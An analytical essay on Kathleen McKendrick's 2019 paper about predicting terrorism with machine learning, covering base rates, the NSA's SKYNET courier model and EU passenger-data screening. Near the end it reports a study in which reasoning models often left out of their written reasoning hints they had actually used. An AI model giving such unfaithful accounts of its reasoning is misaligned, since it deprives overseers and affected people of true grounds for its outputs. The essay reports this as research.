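# Kathleen McKendrick on the technical limits of predicting terrorism with AI

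## What McKendrick's 2019 paper argues

To stop attacks before they happen, counterterrorism services have always had to guess where an attack might come and who might carry it out. Governments, companies and university researchers now try to improve those guesses with machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program works out its own rules from past examples. In *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, Kathleen McKendrick asks how well this works and whether democracies should allow it. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published the paper on 9 August 2019.

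McKendrick was then a British Army major and chartered engineer. She had served in Iraq and Afghanistan and trained NATO personnel in counterterrorism in Ankara. She was a visiting fellow at Chatham House in 2017–18, and in 2017 she wrote a NATO paper on AI in operations planning.

McKendrick explains why AI predicts terrorism poorly, but she does not oppose its use. She argues that prevention already depends on prediction, that present uses of AI to predict terrorism are weak and badly regulated, and that liberal democracies may use it if they meet strict conditions. She took a similar position on weapons a year earlier in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018). She opposed a ban, partly because well-designed automated systems under human control can improve compliance with the laws of war, but she also held that machines have no moral agency and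 cannot make the judgements those laws require.

McKendrick argues that a state spends scarce resources and intrudes on people's rights whether it deters attackers with guards, security checks and the threat of punishment, or denies them the chance to act by arresting plotters and countering recruitment. She therefore treats counterterrorism as an optimisation problem, in which the state seeks security for the majority with as little intrusion as possible. Better prediction would let it search, watch or restrict fewer people. She thinks this matters more as surveillance gets cheaper. The cost of human analysts once limited how many people a state could watch, but automatic face recognition and text analysis are removing that limit. A sound way of choosing whom to watch could replace it.

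All of this assumes that the predictions are good enough to act on. McKendrick surveys three uses: forecasting when and where attacks will happen, finding people vulnerable to radicalization, and identifying terrorists. She concludes that her examples "hint at the possibilities, rather than providing any credible proof of concept".

### Forecasting the time and place of attacks

After one terrorist attack, another tends to be more likely for a while, as happens with burglaries. McKendrick reports that basic models built on this "aftershock effect" have made surprisingly accurate predictions. Researchers still use the idea. *Modeling Terror Attacks with Self-Exciting Point Processes* (2023) covers its mathematical form, in which each event raises the expected rate of further events.

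Her other evidence is thinner. EMBERS, a forecasting system with funding from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, combines several models that draw on news feeds, Twitter, event pages and restaurant-booking apps. McKendrick credits systems of this type with prescient results, but the events she lists for EMBERS are disease outbreaks and civil unrest. Protest organisers, unlike people planning an attack, usually advertise their plans, so success with unrest is weak evidence about terrorism. The start-up PredictifyMe claimed in 2015 that its model, with more than 170 data points, predicted suicide attacks with 72 per cent accuracy. McKendrick notes that nobody can validate the claim and that the company later collapsed. Even if confirmed, the figure would mean little without a definition of accuracy, because if attacks fell on one day in a hundred, predicting "no attack" every day would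 be right 99 per cent of the time.

Academic results need similar care. In *Understanding the dynamics of terrorism events with multiple-discipline datasets and machine learning* (2017), Ding, Ge and colleagues reported 96.6 per cent success in predicting where attacks might occur in 2015. In *Predicting non-state terrorism worldwide* (2021), Python, Bender and colleagues objected that yearly data do not show the short-term dynamics of terrorism and give policymakers no basis for rapid, targeted measures. They instead divided inhabited areas in 13 world regions into 26,551 grid cells, each half a degree across (about 55 kilometres at the equator), and trained models to predict whether an attack would occur in a given cell in a given week.

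The best models scored between 0.81 and 0.97 on data they had not seen in training, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random cell and week with an attack above a random cell and week without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Those scores do not measure the share of alarms that were real, so Python and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly that share averaged over stricter and looser settings of the model. In the Middle East and North Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, where attacks were common, the best models reached 17 to 51 per cent. In five regions where attacks were very rare, including North America and Australasia, they reached 0.2 to 2 per cent. In Central Asia, where attacks occurred in 0.022 per cent of cell-weeks, the best model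 reached only about 1.4 per cent, although that was about 63 times better than chance.

Krieg, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting terrorist attacks in the United States using localized news data*, doubted even the favourable scores. When researchers pool results over a large region, a model can score higher by identifying the places that are often attacked, even if it cannot predict which weeks attacks will happen. They calculated that a rule predicting an attack every day in California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington state, and none elsewhere, has an AUROC of 0.733 for the whole country.

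Krieg and colleagues tested each state separately, with 862 daily measures of news coverage as inputs. Their best model had an AUROC of at least 0.667 in four of the five states, which is better than chance. In California it scored 0.466, no better than guessing, although California had as many attacks as New York (24 each in just under four years). The states outside these five had too few attacks for the models to learn anything useful. Because this study also relied on AUROC, a police force could not tell from its results how many false alarms to expect. Most of the test periods came before some of the data the models learned from, so the models had information about the future that a real forecaster would not have.

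*Spatial intensity modelling of ISIS-related attacks using random forest regression* (Abewardhana, Lakmali and Genovese, July 2026) describes where about 8,000 past attacks clustered between 2012 and 2019. Their model accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in intensity between places, but they state that the method does not suit real-time prediction.

Forecasts by area may therefore help direct patrols where attacks are frequent. McKendrick writes about liberal democracies, several of which are in the regions where nearly every alarm would be false.

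### Finding people

McKendrick describes prototypes for identifying people vulnerable to radicalization but gives no performance figures for them. She suggests that companies could adapt tools that detect suicide risk or mental health problems among their users. She also describes the Redirect Method from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, which steers people who may be susceptible to ISIS propaganda towards videos with a credible counter-narrative. A mistake here does little harm because the wrong person only sees an unwanted video, but the same mistake would do far more harm if it led to a police visit.

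Identifying terrorists is the hardest of the three tasks and has the most serious consequences. McKendrick's main example is SKYNET, a leaked US programme that searched Pakistani phone records for terrorist couriers. She judges that it was not effective in its own right, though it showed that seemingly harmless data can have some predictive value.

She also describes a German search for "sleeper cells", in which the authorities selected people by fixed characteristics such as religious affiliation and checked them against other databases. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled the operation unconstitutional because it intruded on people under no suspicion when no specific threat existed. The authorities had chosen the characteristics from impressions of earlier attacks, which McKendrick considers too weak as evidence. The case connects the legal and technical parts of her argument,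 because European courts ask whether an intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and a method that does not find terrorists is unlikely to be either.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

Four quantities decide whether a search of this kind is useful:

- The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait in question, here involvement in terrorism.
- The false-positive rate is the share of uninvolved people whom a model wrongly flags.
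- Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real.

McKendrick recommends recall and precision as tests of a model, though she glosses precision loosely as the number of false alarms. She does not set out how the quantities fit together. The real cases among the flagged are recall times the base rate, the false ones are the false-positive rate times everyone else, and precision compares the two:

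precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In an invented population of 10 million people that includes 100 terrorists, a model with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would find 90 of the terrorists and flag 99,999 innocent people. Such a model would look excellent in most commercial settings, but its precision here would be about 0.09 per cent. Perfect recall would raise that only to 0.1 per cent. With recall at 90 per cent, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 for half of the flagged people to be terrorists.

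McKendrick illustrates the problem with a crude profile instead of a model. Using a study of Islamist terrorism in the United Kingdom from 1998 to 2015 by the Henry Jackson Society, a think tank, she calculated that less than 0.03 per cent of male converts to Islam are convicted of terrorism, while more than 90 per cent of convicted terrorists are not male converts. If a security service flagged every male convert, it would flag more than 3,300 men wrongly for each one correctly (a precision below 0.03 per cent) and miss more than 90 per cent of the people it was looking for (a recall below 10 per cent).

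In that study, converts made up a larger share of those implicated in terrorism than of British Muslims as a whole. A trait can be more common among terrorists and still be useless for finding them. Convictions leave out attackers who died and plotters nobody caught, but the real rate of involvement would have to be more than 300 times the conviction rate before even one in ten flagged men was involved in terrorism.

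### Why better models are hard to build

McKendrick hopes that AI can improve on such profiles by learning from behaviour across many sources, such as communications, travel, payments and web browsing. To do so, it would have to cut the false-positive rate enormously without losing much recall, and the technical limits she describes are reasons to doubt that it can.

Terrorism is rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. Those examples don't resemble one another much, and they go out of date because tactics evolve fairly quickly. People play many different roles in terrorism and reach them by many pathways, so McKendrick concludes that no list of indicators can definitively show whether someone is involved. She writes that machine learning works well across large populations but predicts individual behaviour poorly.

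Access to data is another obstacle. Agencies face legal limits, especially on data about their own citizens, and technical ones. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, can access only some of the communications that enter or leave the country and can analyse only a small percentage of those. Foreign companies do not reliably comply with requests for data. McKendrick argues that more data produces better models, and that the law should regulate how agencies use data more closely instead of concentrating on access. This is the weakest step in her reasoning. She herself cites John Hollywood, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, who observed that gains in predictive power tend to diminish in predictive policing. Wider access would also bring in mostly records of uninvolved people. It might add detail about each known terrorist, but it would not give models many more examples of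 terrorists to learn from.

Even a promising model needs validation, meaning tests on cases outside its training data to measure its errors. McKendrick found no common standards for this in counterterrorism, and validation was limited in criminal justice too. A 2013 review of the instruments that US correctional agencies use to assess offenders found that most had only one or two US validity studies, often conducted by the instruments' developers. McKendrick also wants tests to cover subgroups, because a model can perform well overall while treating one group unfairly.

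She adds that the people being targeted may try to trick the system. Researchers have altered images in ways that a person barely notices but that cause a program to misidentify them. In one case, a program classified a turtle as a rifle. Her evidence comes from image recognition, so it does not establish how easily someone could cause similar errors in a model of phone or travel records. She worries most about how to correct such errors, because a person can check a doubtful photograph but not a pattern that a machine has drawn from millions of records.

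For these reasons, McKendrick insists that a model's output is "possibility, not proof". An analyst can use it to decide where to look, but it cannot justify an arrest or a restriction.

### Her conditions for use

McKendrick's conditions follow from these weaknesses, and they apply together:

- Developers must validate a model thoroughly before anyone uses it, and an agency should update it in steps instead of letting it adjust itself continuously. McKendrick accepts that this sacrifices some of machine learning's usual advantage as the price of fair use.
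- Machines must carry out the first stage of analysis and discard the data of most people before a human sees them. She regards this as less intrusive than storing everything for later inspection.
- Technical controls must limit access. Only pre-authorised models might query the data, for example, while audit records show who used the system and how. She wants to prevent a counterterrorism database from turning into a general police tool.
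- A person who understands the model's limits must decide on any intervention.
- Access to a set of data must lapse if those data do not yield sufficient predictive value.

McKendrick's preference for automation is open to dispute. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that automatic processing of personal data increases the need for safeguards, and she concedes that people who feel permanently watched may speak and associate less freely, whether or not a human reads their messages.

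The demand for validation is also circular, because an agency has to show that a model works before it can justify access to the data, but needs historical data to find out whether it does. McKendrick would allow experiments with historical data only where there is a reasonable chance of a useful result. She sets no minimum for recall or precision, so her conditions don't specify who decides that a model has failed, or at what point.

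McKendrick writes that sufficient accuracy "may prove to be beyond the bounds of possibility", however sophisticated AI becomes and however much data it receives. If so, her rules would require agencies to retire the models and give up the data access that the models had justified.

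## SKYNET: finding a few couriers among 55 million phones

SKYNET is the only example in McKendrick's paper with an intelligence agency's own error rates for picking out individuals. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tested it on phone records from Pakistan. Former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked slides about the work, and the news site The Intercept (2015) published them.

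McKendrick dates the program to 2007, but the results are later. The NSA slides that report them, *SKYNET* (2012), are dated 5 June 2012, and a companion set uses phone records from November 2011. The 2007 date probably comes from the NSA's classification guide, dated January 2007, which the agency routinely cited on its slides.

### The experiment

The NSA was looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It had the phone numbers of a handful of them and wanted to find other phones that "behave similarly". Its model searched for people who used their phones as the couriers did, whereas investigators normally trace contacts outwards from a known suspect. The search covered every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million phones.

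The NSA worked from metadata, which records when and where someone uses a phone and which numbers are in contact, but not what anyone says. It calculated 80 features for each phone. Couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani phone users, for example, so their phones connected to more cell towers. The companion slides, which The Intercept published on the same day, list other signs analysts looked for, such as a phone that only receives calls, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, frequent powering down, overnight trips and regular visits to particular places.

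In its first attempt, the NSA averaged the features of the known couriers and ranked other phones by how close they came to that average. At the setting that found half of the couriers, this method wrongly flagged 20 per cent of other phones, which would be 11 million of 55 million. Earlier experiments had produced better results, but performance fell once the NSA compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region, which were harder to tell apart from the couriers' phones.

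The NSA then tried a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Each tree is built from a random part of the data and sorts phones with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone connected to more than a certain number of towers in a week. The forest scores a phone by how many trees class it as a courier's.

To test the forest, the NSA used seven pairs of phone number and SIM that belonged to known couriers. It trained the forest on six of the pairs and 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, then checked how highly the forest scored the pair left out. It repeated this for each of the seven pairs. It assumed that every random phone belonged to an innocent person. With the threshold set to catch half of the couriers, the false-positive rate was 0.18 per cent.

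Six couriers are very few to learn from, so the NSA looked for more. It searched its own intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these phones added to the training data, the false-positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent, again at 50 per cent recall. The NSA does not describe any check that the phones' owners were couriers. Analysts had picked them partly because they travelled as analysts expected couriers to travel, so a forest trained on them would learn that expectation too. The mean reciprocal rank, which is highest when the model ranks the missing courier first, got slightly worse, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14.

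### From error rates to flagged phones

Even a false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent produces 4,400 false positives across 55 million phones. The rate of 0.18 per cent would have produced 99,000. McKendrick's figure of about 15,000 is too high because she applied the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population, then approaching 200 million, rather than to the 55 million phones the NSA had searched.

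Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knows. The table calculates precision for three assumed numbers of couriers, with recall at 50 per cent.

| Real couriers (assumed) | Couriers found | Precision at a 0.18% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.008% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 8,800 | 4,400 | 4.3% | 50% |

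With 100 couriers, about 99 of every 100 flagged phones would belong to someone else, but a flagged phone would still be about 6,000 times more likely to be a courier's than a phone picked at random. Half of the flagged phones would belong to couriers only if there were 8,800 couriers. These figures support McKendrick's mixed verdict on the model.

An analyst doesn't have to look at all 4,400. The NSA ranked the 55 million phones and counted how many at the top it was already monitoring, or had "tasked". It found 6 in the top 100 and 21 in the top 500, compared with the 0.13 and 0.64 expected from random selection. The NSA took this as a sign that it was "on the right track".

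The evidence is weaker than it looks. If random selection yields 0.64 tasked phones in 500, the NSA was monitoring roughly 70,000 of the 55 million, presumably for many reasons, so a tasked phone was not necessarily a courier's. The NSA also does not say whether it excluded the forest's training phones from the count. If it did not, some of the 21 may be training examples. The other 479 phones in the top 500 could have been new leads or false alarms. The NSA could have investigated a random sample of them to find out, but it reports no such check.

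### Seven couriers and eight false alarms

The rates are based on very few cases. In a test with 100,000 random phones, 0.008 per cent is 8 phones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate is about 0.0035 to 0.016 per cent, or about 1,900 to 8,700 false positives among 55 million phones.

Recall is far less certain. Half of seven couriers means three or four. If the forest found three, the 95 per cent interval for its true recall is 10 to 82 per cent, and if it found four, 18 to 90 per cent. If there were 1,000 couriers, precision would be about 1 per cent with the worst of these values for both rates and about 32 per cent with the best.

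The rarity of terrorism makes models hard to test as well as to build. *Model Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides on machine learning, recommends at least 500 test examples and ideally 10,000 or more. The NSA had plenty of ordinary phones but only seven couriers, and it would have needed about 100 couriers to estimate recall to within 10 percentage points. Testing more random phones would have made the estimate of false positives more precise, but not the estimate of recall.

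Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made similar criticisms of the experiment. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA had too little training data, that the data were unrepresentative, and that it did not validate the model adequately. The seven couriers all served the same leadership. If they also used the same routes or followed the same instructions, a model trained on six of them would have found the seventh more easily than it would have found a courier from another network.

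*Popular Science's Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes a harsher objection from Ball, that the results are worthless if the NSA tested the model on the records it had trained it on. This objection does not apply to the couriers, because the NSA left each one out of training before testing the model on it. It may apply to the random phones, since the NSA does not state whether the 100,000 phones in the test were different from the 100,000 in training. If they were the same, the model had already learned to class them as innocent, and it would raise more false alarms among phones outside the training data.

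The assumption that none of the random phones belonged to couriers had a small effect in the opposite direction. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a random sample of 100,000 phones would include about two of theirs, so one of the eight phones counted as false alarms might have been a courier's.

### Leads or a kill list

Press reports in early 2016 suggested that SKYNET might be causing the deaths of thousands of innocent people in US drone strikes. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian that the slides described a preliminary experiment in finding leads, and that there was no evidence that it had produced a kill list.

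The slides mostly support him. The NSA calls its results preliminary and says much remains to be done. In the companion slides, the courier models are one of many tools, and a person reviews the travel reports and decides which deserve attention. The numbers don't fit an automatic kill list either. At a 0.18 per cent false-positive rate, the model would have flagged 99,000 innocent people's phones in a single search, far more than the 3,994 people Popular Science said US drones had killed in Pakistan since 2004.

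SKYNET could still have contributed to a decision to kill someone. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt...* considers it unlikely that the program chose targets alone, and more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources that analysts and commanders used. If so, it matters how much weight they gave it, because membership of a suspect network is not enough to make someone a lawful target. A person who sees a high score may also stop looking for innocent explanations, so the quality of human review depends on how well the reviewer understands the score.

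### A journalist who looked like a courier

The NSA used Ahmad Zaidan as an example on a slide presenting its findings. His was probably the phone with the highest score among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide gives his terrorist watch list number, describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he worked for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan, the television channel's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad, reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. In 2004 someone left a videotaped message from bin Laden at the gate of Zaidan's office. A reporter in that job travels to the same cities as al-Qaeda's couriers and has good reasons to be careful with his phone. The Intercept found the basis for the NSA's label unclear. Zaidan called the monitoring of journalists immoral and unethical.

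Zaidan already had a number on the watch list, and the blog emptywheel pointed out that the model had re-identified an existing target. That makes the case more troubling as a test, because the NSA counted a high score for a phone under surveillance as a success. If an earlier suspicion was mistaken, the model would seem to confirm it.

The model measured whether someone used a phone as couriers do, but the NSA wanted to know whether he worked for al-Qaeda. The philosopher Adrian Yee examines this kind of gap in *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis* (2024). A measure has construct validity if it reliably tracks what it is meant to measure. A model can be very good at finding phones that resemble seven couriers' phones and still lack construct validity as a detector of terrorists. More phone records would not help, because a reporter and a courier may leave the same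 records.

Yee also argues that governments, and even agencies of the same government, define terrorism differently, and that whether someone regards a violent act as terrorism depends partly on their values. Whoever labels the training data builds one of these definitions into the model. The meaning may also shift over time, so that a model trained on old cases no longer matches what its users mean by terrorism. The training data is also incomplete, because the attackers are unknown in nearly half of the attacks recorded worldwide between 2002 and 2019. Yee concludes that agencies should at most use machine learning to recognise particular people they already consider terrorists, for example by face, and not to find unknown terrorists.

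The dispute over definitions matters less for SKYNET than Yee suggests, because "courier for al-Qaeda's leaders" is a fairly precise category. Yee's argument is stronger against models that look for "terrorists" or "radicalized" people in general. Yee also treats the use of SKYNET in drone strikes as established, but the slides do not show that it was used this way.

Analysts can also misidentify a phone's owner. Yee cites a source who told The Intercept that this sometimes happened in the drone program. Months or years later, the source said, analysts would realise that a phone they had been following belonged to the target's mother.

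### Sageman's base rate

In 2012, Pakistan had al-Qaeda leaders in hiding and couriers who carried their messages. The targets of such a search are even rarer in Western countries. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, estimates in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (2021) that about 3 people per 100 million in the West become "global neojihadi" terrorists each year. He argues that any imperfect indicator will therefore produce many false positives.

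The underlying count comes from his earlier book, *Misunderstanding Terrorism*. The Intercept (2017) reports that he found 66 jihadist plots in Western countries between 2002 and 2012, with 220 perpetrators. He averages this to 22 perpetrators a year in a population of about 700 million.

Sageman imagines a test that catches every terrorist and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Applied to all 700 million people, it would find the 22 terrorists and flag 7 million innocent people, so about one flagged person in 318,000 would be a terrorist. Sageman applies it only to the roughly 25 million Muslims in these countries. It would then flag 250,000 innocent people, and about one flagged person in 11,000 would be a terrorist. Precision improves 28-fold, but only because the search singles out one religion, and the test is still useless as a basis for arrest. According to Uproxx, Sageman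 adds that policing whole communities this way increases the alienation that gives rise to political violence.

SKYNET's best reported rates would give better results, but still too many false positives. With a false-positive rate of 0.008 per cent and 50 per cent recall, a search of 700 million people would find 11 of the 22 terrorists and wrongly flag 56,000 other people. Even with perfect recall, a model reaches 50 per cent precision only when its false-positive rate is as low as the base rate, which here is about one in 32 million.

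Sageman's base rate may be too low. He counts only the new jihadists in known plots each year, and the count in his book ends before the wave of attacks linked to ISIS. A security service also wants to find recruiters, financiers and people with other ideologies. But even if the real number were 100 times higher, his test of 25 million people would find 2,200 terrorists and flag about 250,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people flagged would be terrorists.

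He also assumes that the police jail everyone the test flags, whereas McKendrick would treat a flag only as a reason for a human to investigate further. A second check with a 1 per cent false-positive rate could cut 250,000 wrongly flagged people to 2,500, and a third could cut them to 25, but only if their errors are independent. Someone like Zaidan would probably fail several checks in a row, because his travel, contacts and phone use would all look suspicious for the same reason. The second check would also have to examine 250,000 people.

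### Measuring errors and narrowing the search

McKendrick accepts that the false-positive problem "may be intractable", but replies that an agency can at least measure a model's errors and compare them with those of its present methods. Tips from neighbours and officers' hunches also produce false positives, and usually nobody counts them. If a model found as many terrorists as these methods while flagging fewer innocent people, rejecting it for its errors would leave more innocent people under suspicion.

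SKYNET supports only part of this reply. An agency can estimate a false-positive rate from a large random sample of the public, because almost everyone is innocent. To estimate recall, it needs known terrorists, and to learn the precision of a search, it has to investigate some of the people it flags. The NSA reported a false-positive rate to three decimal places, but it could not have known whether 1 per cent or 30 per cent of its flagged phones belonged to couriers. McKendrick's comparison also needs the error rates of present methods, and she cites none.

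The case for prediction is stronger when it is used on people already under suspicion, as MI5 has tried with its closed cases, because the base rate is much higher among them. Suppose a service has a list of 2,000 suspects, 40 of whom are planning violence. A model with 50 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would flag 20 of them and about 20 others. Half of the people flagged would be real threats, although the same model would be hopeless in the general population. The service would also need no new data on millions of people who are not suspects.

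However, the model's error rate would probably not stay at 1 per cent. People often become suspects because they have travelled to the same places and met the same people as terrorists, so they are harder to distinguish from terrorists than random members of the public are. The NSA had the same difficulty when it compared its couriers with phones that had stayed in the region. The service would have to measure the error rate again on people from its own list. It would also have to keep watching the 20 dangerous people whom the model ranked low. Searching the list would never find an attacker who was not on it.

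## Screening air passengers and visa applicants: opaque models and testing

European police screen air passengers for people already on a list and for strangers whose bookings resemble those of past offenders. Both searches use the passenger name record (PNR), the file an airline creates when someone books a flight. It can show the itinerary, contact details, payment method, travel agent, seat and baggage. Airlines collect these details for their own business, and nobody verifies them.

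The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) allows this screening to fight terrorism and serious crime. Airlines send the records to a national Passenger Information Unit one to two days before departure, and the unit's software checks each booking against databases of people and objects the police are looking for. It can also check bookings against "pre-determined criteria", which are rules that officials set in advance. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive, gives examples, such as a passenger who booked through an agency that traffickers use, chose a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would, or has luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. An officer then reviews each match and either discards it or passes it to the police or customs.

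### How many matches survive review

The Commission reports rates for the EU as a whole. German figures are more detailed because members of the party Die Linke keep asking the government for them in parliament. The Bundestag published the answers for 2022 in *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*, for 2024 in *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and for 2025 in *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). For 2019 to 2021, *EU PNR directive Germany stored and processed 63 million passengers* (2022) gives only the share of matches that officers discarded.

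| | Passengers screened | Automatic matches | Passed on after review | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | – | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | – | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 19% |
| Germany, 2019 | – | – | – | 2% |
| Germany, 2020 | – | – | – | 7% |
| Germany, 2021 | – | – | – | 12% |
| Germany, 2022 | – | 441,608 | 87,845 | 20% |
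| Germany, 2024 | 153.7 million | 214,240 | 89,982 | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 176.9 million | 247,042 | 100,406 | 41% |

Germany's system was even less accurate at first. According to an earlier Bundestag paper, 99.7 per cent of its first 94,098 matches were unusable. Common causes of false matches were similar spellings of names, missing birth dates and errors in converting names from other scripts. Some of the later improvement may come from how the government counts matches, since the figures for 2024 and 2025 count repeated matches for one passenger on one flight as one case.

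A match that survives review does not necessarily identify a dangerous passenger. In 2025 the German unit passed on 76,204 matches with alerts for objects, a category that includes stolen passports, and the government has no figures on what came of them. At the airports, officers met 12,819 people who really were the person in the alert, or about 7 in every 100,000 passengers. Of the alerts for these people, 1,556 were for arrest and 5,408 were only for an open check. The government has no finer breakdown, so it is impossible to tell how many were related to terrorism.

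The figures are also almost no use for judging prediction. A watchlist comparison establishes who someone is, and only the pre-determined criteria pick out people the police do not yet know. The criteria produced 4,615 of the German cases in 2025, less than 2 per cent, and the government does not say how many of those survived. The survival rate for watchlist matches would be 39.5 per cent if all of them did and 41.4 per cent if none did, so the overall rate measures name matching.

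The Commission gives examples rather than rates for the criteria. In one, the criteria flagged a passenger who might have been travelling to a terrorist training camp, and the authorities later confirmed that the passenger belonged to a violent extremist organisation. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's data protection authorities, objected in a letter that a few cases must be weighed against the large amount of data processed. It also doubted that the police had needed PNR data in one of the Commission's cases.

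### The 2022 ruling

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's PNR law, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In June 2022 the CJEU upheld the PNR directive but interpreted it narrowly. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), for example, allows a state to screen all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The EDPB (2025) has since given the national units guidance on how to adapt and limit their processing. At the end of 2025 Germany, which selects routes by a risk assessment, was still screening every incoming route from other EU countries.

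The judges put the share of false positives in 2018 and 2019 at five in six or more. The share calculated from the Commission's rates is slightly lower for 2019, at about 81 per cent. The judges held that so many errors limit the system's suitability but do not make it unsuitable, because it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. Its suitability "essentially depends" on officers checking the matches properly. Units must therefore have objective standards for these checks and keep records of them, and they may not pass on a match that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion. They must also revise their criteria regularly to reduce false positives, and the criteria must take account of signs of innocence as well as guilt.

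This reliance on human review explains why the CJEU ruled against self-learning systems. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and criteria are not pre-determined if a system can change them, or their weight, without human intervention or review. The court also objected to the systems' opacity. If no one can understand why a program produced a match, the officer's review becomes pointless and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court, particularly when he or she suspects discrimination. The authorities do not have to show a passenger the criteria during the administrative procedure, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court.

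The legal commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria. A model that officials train once, approve and then freeze might satisfy the directive's wording, because it does not change its own criteria. The objection about opacity would still apply if nobody could tell why the model flagged a particular person.

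An officer can check a watchlist match by comparing birth dates. A match with a written rule comes with a reason, so a passenger flagged for an odd route can explain that the direct flight was full. A high score from a model like SKYNET's random forest gives the officer nothing to compare, so the officer must investigate from scratch or trust the score. *States' Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022), published by the ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, argues that people cannot effectively challenge a measure unless they know the facts behind it. It adds that if a model learns from data what counts as a threat, the meaning of "threat" may widen without any official noticing.

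McKendrick accepts that redress is weak. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights against fully automated decisions, but she finds it unclear whether those rights apply when a human plays some part. Government agencies also have an exemption. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, has ruled against the government, but it holds some of its proceedings in secret.

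### Publishing performance instead of the method

McKendrick proposes that agencies publish how well a model performs and keep its method secret. She imagines an airport model that selects people for searches by their travel patterns, payment methods and physical signs of unease. If it had halved the number of searches, the authorities could tell travellers this, which might ease the fear that officers choose people by race.

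That figure would not be enough. If officers search 500 people instead of 1,000 and find 5 offenders instead of 10, they have halved the searches without choosing any better. The remaining searches could still fall mostly on one ethnic group. The authorities would also have to publish how many searches found something, an estimate of how many offenders the model missed, and how each of these figures differs between groups. McKendrick recommends such measures elsewhere in her paper, including tests on subgroups.

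EU law requires much less. The directive obliges states to tell the Commission only two things each year: how many passengers' data they collected and how many passengers they identified for further examination. Neither number measures how many matches were correct. The fuller German figures depend on what members of parliament ask. In 2025 the government listed 83 active "patterns", as it calls the pre-determined criteria, and how many days each had been running. In 2026 the members asked for the running times again but cited the wrong question number, and the government declined to answer.

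Her other conditions, validation before use and a ban on models that update themselves, meet the court's first objection. She concedes that a model may become less useful if it cannot update itself. That matters in passenger screening, where the Commission says units must quickly notice when criminals change routes, and adapt the screening criteria. The German list suggests that people can update the criteria fairly often, since 42 of the 83 patterns had been running for less than six months, though the oldest dated from December 2021. The list does not show whether the newer patterns worked better.

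Measured accuracy meets only part of the court's second objection, because the court asked for reasons in the individual case and McKendrick offers statistics about all cases together. Those statistics can show that a system is accurate enough to justify the intrusion, and measurements by group can expose discrimination that no single passenger could prove. But an officer cannot use them to determine whether a particular match is wrong. If an agency publishes that 41 per cent of a model's matches are correct, a flagged passenger learns that the match is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right, but not which fact to dispute. A court reviewing the case would have the same difficulty.

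Models that generate explanations could in principle supply the reasons, but the explanations are not always true. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These were general chatbots answering test questions, but a screening model with the same fault would be worse than one that gave no reasons, because the officer might check a reason that had not produced the match.

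A safer use of machine learning would be to search past data for possible rules, which officials could read, test and adopt or reject. Some EU states already test their rules on historical data. The officer and the passenger would still deal with a written rule. Such a system would probably satisfy both of the court's objections, but it could not use any pattern too complicated to write down.

### Deceiving a screening system

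Secrecy about the method also has a practical purpose, because people who know the rules can avoid them. A trafficker, for example, can book directly with the airline, pay by card and pack a suitable bag. A group can still work out secret rules by sending members on harmless trips and noting who gets stopped, and it has more time to do so if the model is not updated. Unpredictable checks of passengers the model did not flag would make this harder.

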